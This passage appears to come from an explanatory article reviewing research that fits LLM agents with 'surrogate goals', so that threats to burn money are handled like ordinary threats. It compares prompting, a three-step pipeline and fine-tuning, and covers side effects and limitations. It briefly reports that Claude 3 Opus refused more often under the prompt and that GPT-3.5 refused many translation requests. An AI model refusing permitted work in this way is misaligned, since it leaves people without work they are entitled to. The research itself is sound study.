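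The researchers therefore gave the models detailed instructions to give in to severe and credible threats and to ignore empty or silly ones. One example of a threat to ignore was a customer threatening to leave a negative review unless he got $10,000 off a car. These instructions partly determined how often the models gave in, so the results are weak evidence of how readily an agent would give in without them.

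The team then compared three main ways of adding the surrogate goal.

**Prompting.** The model received an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples of the different kinds of threat.

Software first asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the software asked the model in a separate request to translate it into the corresponding normal threat. In a third request, it asked the model to decide whether to give in to the translated threat. This last request didn't mention burning money, so the model couldn't reason that the threat was harmless. The researchers also tried a version in which they had trained GPT-3.5 specifically to translate.

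**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on examples. In April 2024, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the simplest version, they trained it to answer surrogate threats exactly as it had answered the matching normal threats. It therefore learned to respond to threats to burn money with reasoning about rumours, which worked surprisingly well. Training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4 worked less well.

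### What worked, and at what cost

A good method should change only how the model responds to surrogate threats. To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly implemented goal might, for instance, waste its principal's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes.

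The last column of the table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would act to save the money in those scenarios.

| Method | Surrogate threats treated like normal ones | Response to normal threats | Response to pointless threats | Change in scenarios without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much less closely than with the other methods | Changed considerably | Varied between models | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
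| Three steps | Closely | Almost unchanged | Good | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Most closely | Almost unchanged | Good | About 9 points |

Prompting also reduced general ability the most. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests with the surrogate-goal prompt, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4 did as well as before. The other two methods had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because of its small side effects.

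Fine-tuning's small lead over the three-step method is weak evidence that it works better. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with the three-step method that model refused so many translations that they got usable answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. They therefore had no model on which to compare the two methods cleanly. The poor result for prompting is more convincing because it held across several models, although current models follow long instructions better and might do well with a prompt alone.

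The experiment tested whether an agent can show equal concern for both kinds of threat. It included no threateners who could choose between threats, so it didn't test whether they would understand the scheme, believe it or switch to burning money. The three-step method may have an advantage here because its rules are in a short program that outsiders could inspect. A marketplace that ran its users' agents could confirm that the program was switched on.

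The scenarios also matched the two threats only on monetary cost. The researchers labelled the normal threat as immoral to carry out in 69 of the 101 scenarios. ScamCo might face a lawsuit for spreading false rumours, but is unlikely to face one for burning its own cash. In practice, it could therefore lose less by carrying out the surrogate threat, which would encourage extortion, as in the last row of the bicycle table.

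The agents also had only two options, giving in or refusing, whereas a real target has others. A business facing a negative advertising campaign can respond with positive advertisements, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that the equivalent response to burning money isn't clear. A normal threat may also affect a third party that a surrogate threat would not.

### Recognising threats

The models' early willingness to give in to pointless threats raises the question of how they decide what counts as a threat. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, addresses this question. Smith and colleagues list it as forthcoming in 2026 and say it examines how language-model agents reason about threats and offers, rather than how effectively they use them. Its findings will matter most for principals who want their agents to refuse threats, because such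 an agent must correctly classify every proposal the other side makes.

*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes planned tests of how models reason about commitments. The tests are meant to catch clear mistakes that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives. In DiGiovanni's experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material.

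An agent using the three-step method needs less judgement than one that must refuse all threats. It only has to recognise when someone is threatening to burn their own banknotes, which people rarely talk about doing for any other reason. It can respond to everything else, including the seller's truthful warning about her neighbour, as it would have without the surrogate goal.
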